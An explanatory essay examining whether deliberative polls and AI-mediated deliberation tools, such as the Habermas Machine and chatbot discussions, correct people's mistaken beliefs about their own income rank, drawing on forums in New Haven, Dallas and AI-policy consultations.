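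Neuman objects that educated and affluent people write more of the text that models learn from, and that English is overrepresented in it. A model that favors the worst-off might be reasoning impartially, but it might also be averaging its training text, repeating the views of influential institutions, or using language that its developers rewarded.

Neuman proposes distinguishing these explanations by asking a model the same question with no assigned identity, as a rich person, as a poor person, and from behind a veil of ignorance. Researchers could also replace familiar groups with invented ones, such as Orins and Belans, and vary which group is poor. A model that applies a principle should favor whichever group has less, while one that repeats its training data may change its answer when the familiar names return.

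A model might avoid some of voters' mistakes because it may have learned the actual income distribution from published statistics. But it has also learned from people's descriptions of their own lives. If rich and poor writers both describe themselves as ordinary, combining their accounts will not show how much their incomes differ.

Neuman would let models advise but not decide, and wants the people affected to be able to correct how a model represents them. But someone who tells the model what people with average incomes need may be describing people who are much richer or poorer than average.

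## Do deliberative polls correct people's view of their own position?

Someone who is wrong about what average people earn might notice the mistake at a deliberative poll, which brings together people with very different incomes. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study and discuss it. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The last column below covers whether the woman in Buenos Aires, who believes her rank is 60% when it is 30%, could discover her mistake at each step.

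| Step | What happens | Could she learn her rank? |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | Organizers ask a random sample for their views | Only if they also ask about her income and tell her where it ranks |
| Briefing | Participants read arguments for and against each proposal | Only if the booklet shows how many households earn less than a given income |
| Small groups | About a dozen people discuss the proposals with a moderator | Perhaps, by comparing herself with the others |
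| Experts | Groups put questions to panels with opposing views | Only if a group asks about the income distribution |
| Second survey | Participants answer the first survey again in confidence | No |

Most briefings and panels cover general facts, such as who pays a tax. These facts can correct a participant's mistake about the tax without correcting a mistake about their own rank.

The small groups are more promising, because people tend to judge the whole country by the people they usually see. In a random group of 13, she can expect three or four of the other 12 to be poorer than she is, whereas her belief about her rank implies seven. Chance might make it two or five, but the group is more representative of the country than her neighborhood is. If she gives it as much weight as her old impression, her estimate of her rank will fall from 60% to about 45%.

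This works only if she learns what the others earn. People discussing taxes may mention their rent or medical bills, but few say what they earn. Even co-workers in the Danish survey often seemed not to know one another's pay. The group also has to resemble the country. If mostly well-off people accept the invitation, she may think she is poorer than she is.

### Sharing taxes around New Haven

In March 2002, residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and nearby towns spent a weekend discussing whether their towns should share property-tax revenue from new businesses. Sharing could move revenue from towns that attract many businesses to towns that attract few. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues report in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* that organizers interviewed 1,032 people and that 133 came.

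The participants also discussed whether to expand the local airport. Half of the 16 small groups started with revenue sharing and half with the airport, then they switched topics on Saturday afternoon. Everyone took the survey again between the two sessions. The researchers scored views from −1, for full local control of tax revenue, to 1, for sharing through voluntary agreements or state incentives.

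| Average score | Before the weekend | After the first session | End of the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed revenue sharing first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Discussed the airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

Both halves had received the same briefing booklet, but people who had so far discussed only the airport had not changed their minds about taxes or learned much about them. Their share of correct answers to two questions on revenue sharing rose from 27% to 34%, while the share among those who had discussed revenue sharing rose from 24% to 64%. The booklet may have had little effect because many people did not absorb it until they had to talk about it.

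Participants became more redistributive, but they also moved further toward voluntary sharing or incentives and away from a state requirement to share. By the end, 80% ranked the four options consistently with a single scale from local control to compulsory sharing, up from 52%. That makes it more likely that some option will beat every other in a majority vote. But people can agree on where the options fall on that scale and still be wrong about what each would cost them.

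The researchers tested participants' knowledge with eight questions. One was whether towns with the most valuable property tend to have the lowest tax rates, which they do. A suburban homeowner could learn from this that her low tax rate reflects her town's wealth. None of the questions covered a household's own income rank.

Residents of New Haven, which is poorer than most of its suburbs, moved in the same direction and by as much as residents of the other towns. If people had mainly discovered whether their own town would gain, the two groups should have moved apart. Farrar and colleagues suspect that participants sometimes start to think about a wider public interest. They suggest testing this by checking whether people's backgrounds predict their views better after a discussion that clarifies their own interests, and worse after one that turns their attention to the public interest.

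### Taxes and benefits in a Dallas hotel

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States completed a deliberative poll in Dallas called America in One Room. They discussed 47 proposals on five subjects, including the economy. The organizers' summary, *America in One Room*, reports large changes on several economic proposals:

| Support among all participants | Before | After |
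|---|---|---|
| Federal minimum wage of $15 an hour | 54% | 39% |
| Government savings bond for every newborn | 43% | 13% |
| Universal basic income | 17% | 10% |
| Free public college for students who could not otherwise afford it | 47% | 43% |
| Extending a tax credit for low-income workers to more of the middle class | 73% | 81% |

A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending, and their views hardly changed. Most of the lost support came from Democrats, who, according to Fishkin and colleagues, worried about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on places with different costs. A person can accept these reasons to doubt a policy without changing her view of her own economic position.

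Views on taxing the rich changed less. Democrats' average support for a wealth tax fell from 8.2 to 7.3 on a 0-to-10 scale, while Republicans' stayed near 3.9. Support for repealing the estate tax barely changed in either party. In the earlier experiment by Kuziemko and colleagues, telling people how few estates pay this tax had a large effect. But the Dallas question already mentioned that the tax applied only to individuals worth at least $11 million, so most participants probably knew from the start that they would not pay it.

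On average, participants moved to the right on the economy. Self-interest could explain this shift if most of them had learned that they were richer than they thought, but the worries about cost could also explain it. The organizers would have needed to know where people believed they ranked to distinguish between these explanations. Their seven knowledge questions covered subjects such as trade agreements and the tax rate on capital gains. Participants' scores rose from 46% to 60%, while the control group's rose by one point. Afterward, 95% of participants agreed that they had "learned a lot about people very different from me". The small groups would need to teach people about others to correct rank errors, but participants may have learned about other people's health or work and not their incomes.

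Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later and found that participants had moved much of the way back to their original policy views. Compared with the control group, deliberation seemed to have no lasting effect on these views. The groups' voting plans did differ a year later, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group.

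Fishkin and colleagues reasonably argue that fading does not matter if the purpose is to advise a government, because the advice comes from what people think while the arguments are fresh. But if the small groups did correct people's sense of their rank, that correction might also fade once participants went home to the same neighbors, as most of the correction did within a year in Germany.

### Polarization, domination and the choice of facts

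The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to push groups toward extremes, because members want to fit in and mostly hear arguments for the side they already favor. Fishkin and colleagues reply that participants in a deliberative poll hear arguments for both sides and are never asked for a show of hands. In Dallas, the parties' average views moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had sharply divided them beforehand. People who had started at 0 or 10 moved inward on all 26. They could only move in that direction, but they moved significantly further than people in the control group who had started at the same extremes. Still, members of a group balanced by party can share a mistake about income, such as believing that they are all near the middle of the distribution.

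Another worry is that confident, educated people will dominate the discussion. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, list this among the main criticisms of small-group discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that people with more time and knowledge may also be more likely to attend. In New Haven, a third of participants had been to graduate school, compared with an eighth of the voting-age population, although participants' incomes were typical. Organizers try to limit domination with trained moderators and confidential surveys. The Dallas results do not show a consistent shift toward the interests of the rich. Participants turned against the minimum wage increase, but Republicans' support for a lower corporate tax rate fell from 5.8 to 3.5.

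Organizers also choose which facts participants see. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) treat deliberative polls as a good standard for how people should change their minds, but acknowledge that no expert can select briefing material from a neutral standpoint. In Dallas, advisers with opposing views checked the booklet, and groups could send questions to neutral fact-checkers during the event. Asking questions helps participants with facts they know they lack, but a woman who is sure that she earns more than most people has no reason to ask what most people earn.

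### Forums on AI

AI companies have used deliberative polls to ask how their products should behave. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a forum on chatbots. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report on 1,545 participants in four countries and 1,108 people in control groups. Participants considered how human chatbots should seem, which sources they should cite, and whether they should use a person's past conversations. A later forum, described in Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), asked nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey how proactive AI agents should be. (Agents are systems that carry out tasks for a user.)

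In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in a forum with 503 people in the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored using AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them for medical and financial tasks. They were more open to those uses if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of guessing it from their location or language.

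Few of these questions concern who should get what, so a mistake about income rank probably had little effect on the answers. Such a mistake could matter more for an October 2025 poll described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. In that poll, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed rules for algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. A man who wrongly thinks his income is typical of rental applicants may expect a screening algorithm to treat him well, and see little need for a right to appeal. This is an inference from the tax evidence, and nobody seems to have measured such mistakes.

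### When AI joins the discussion

AI can also take over part of the discussion. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested with 5,734 people. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the winning statement. Members criticize it, and the system writes a revision.

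Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports, and groups disagreed less afterward. Disagreement did not fall in groups that held discussions without a mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

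People's misjudgment of their own position illustrates this objection. Suppose a cleaner, a teacher and a surgeon discuss how to pay for universal childcare, and each writes that average earners like themselves cannot afford more tax. The machine could correctly predict that all three would endorse the statement "The rich should pay, and average earners should be spared". If this became policy, the surgeon's taxes would go up, which he did not expect. Because the machine takes each opinion as given, it can produce a statement that all three accept without correcting their mistaken views of their own position.

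*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a more recent design, used in an experiment at Google DeepMind. Participants read a short factual primer on a policy and gave their views. Some then reflected on the policy with an AI system, while others reflected without one or watched an unrelated video. All of them then discussed the policy in groups of three. A primer like this could easily include the income distribution.

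Other designs remove the people a participant might learn from. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) compares three ways of drafting AI policy. In the first, a participant talks with four AI agents playing invented characters. In the second, an agent interviews her and speaks for her. In the third, a single AI system interviews her and writes the policy. If a participant in the first design judges the country by the characters she meets, her sense of her own rank will depend on how their inventor wrote them.

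Hewitt and colleagues provide some evidence on what changes when a chatbot replaces group discussion. They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six chatbots about 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls, including nine on taxes and benefits, or, in the control group, about travel. Views tended to shift in the same direction as in the original polls, but only among people who discussed the proposals. The gap between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink, as it had in the original polls. Chatbots may therefore reproduce the effect of hearing arguments better than the effect of meeting opponents. If errors about income rank shrink mainly because people meet others with different incomes, a chatbot will not correct them unless it asks for the user's income and tells them where it ranks.

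### Measuring it directly

No organizer of these forums is known to have asked participants where they thought they ranked, so whether deliberation corrects rank errors is an open question. Organizers could answer it by adding a few questions to a poll on taxes. They would ask participants and the control group for their household income and perceived rank in the first survey, and for their perceived rank again after the last discussion. If only the participants' errors shrank, deliberation corrected them.

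The organizers would then tell a random half of the participants their true rank before the final policy questions. Waiting until the discussions are over keeps people from sharing the information with the other half. If the two halves gave the same answers, and those told their rank believed it, any remaining mistakes about rank would not be distorting the poll's result. As in the survey experiments, organizers should look separately at people who had placed themselves too high and those who had placed themselves too low.

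A poll the size of the one in Dallas could answer the first question. If rank errors typically vary by 20 percentage points, it could reliably detect an improvement of three or four points. It is probably too small to answer the second. Among left-leaning Germans, a 30-point correction changed support for redistribution by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Detecting a change that size would take roughly 270 people in each half, all with 30-point errors. But the Stanford lab has run more than 150 deliberative polls, and it could combine results from several future ones if it asked the same questions in each.
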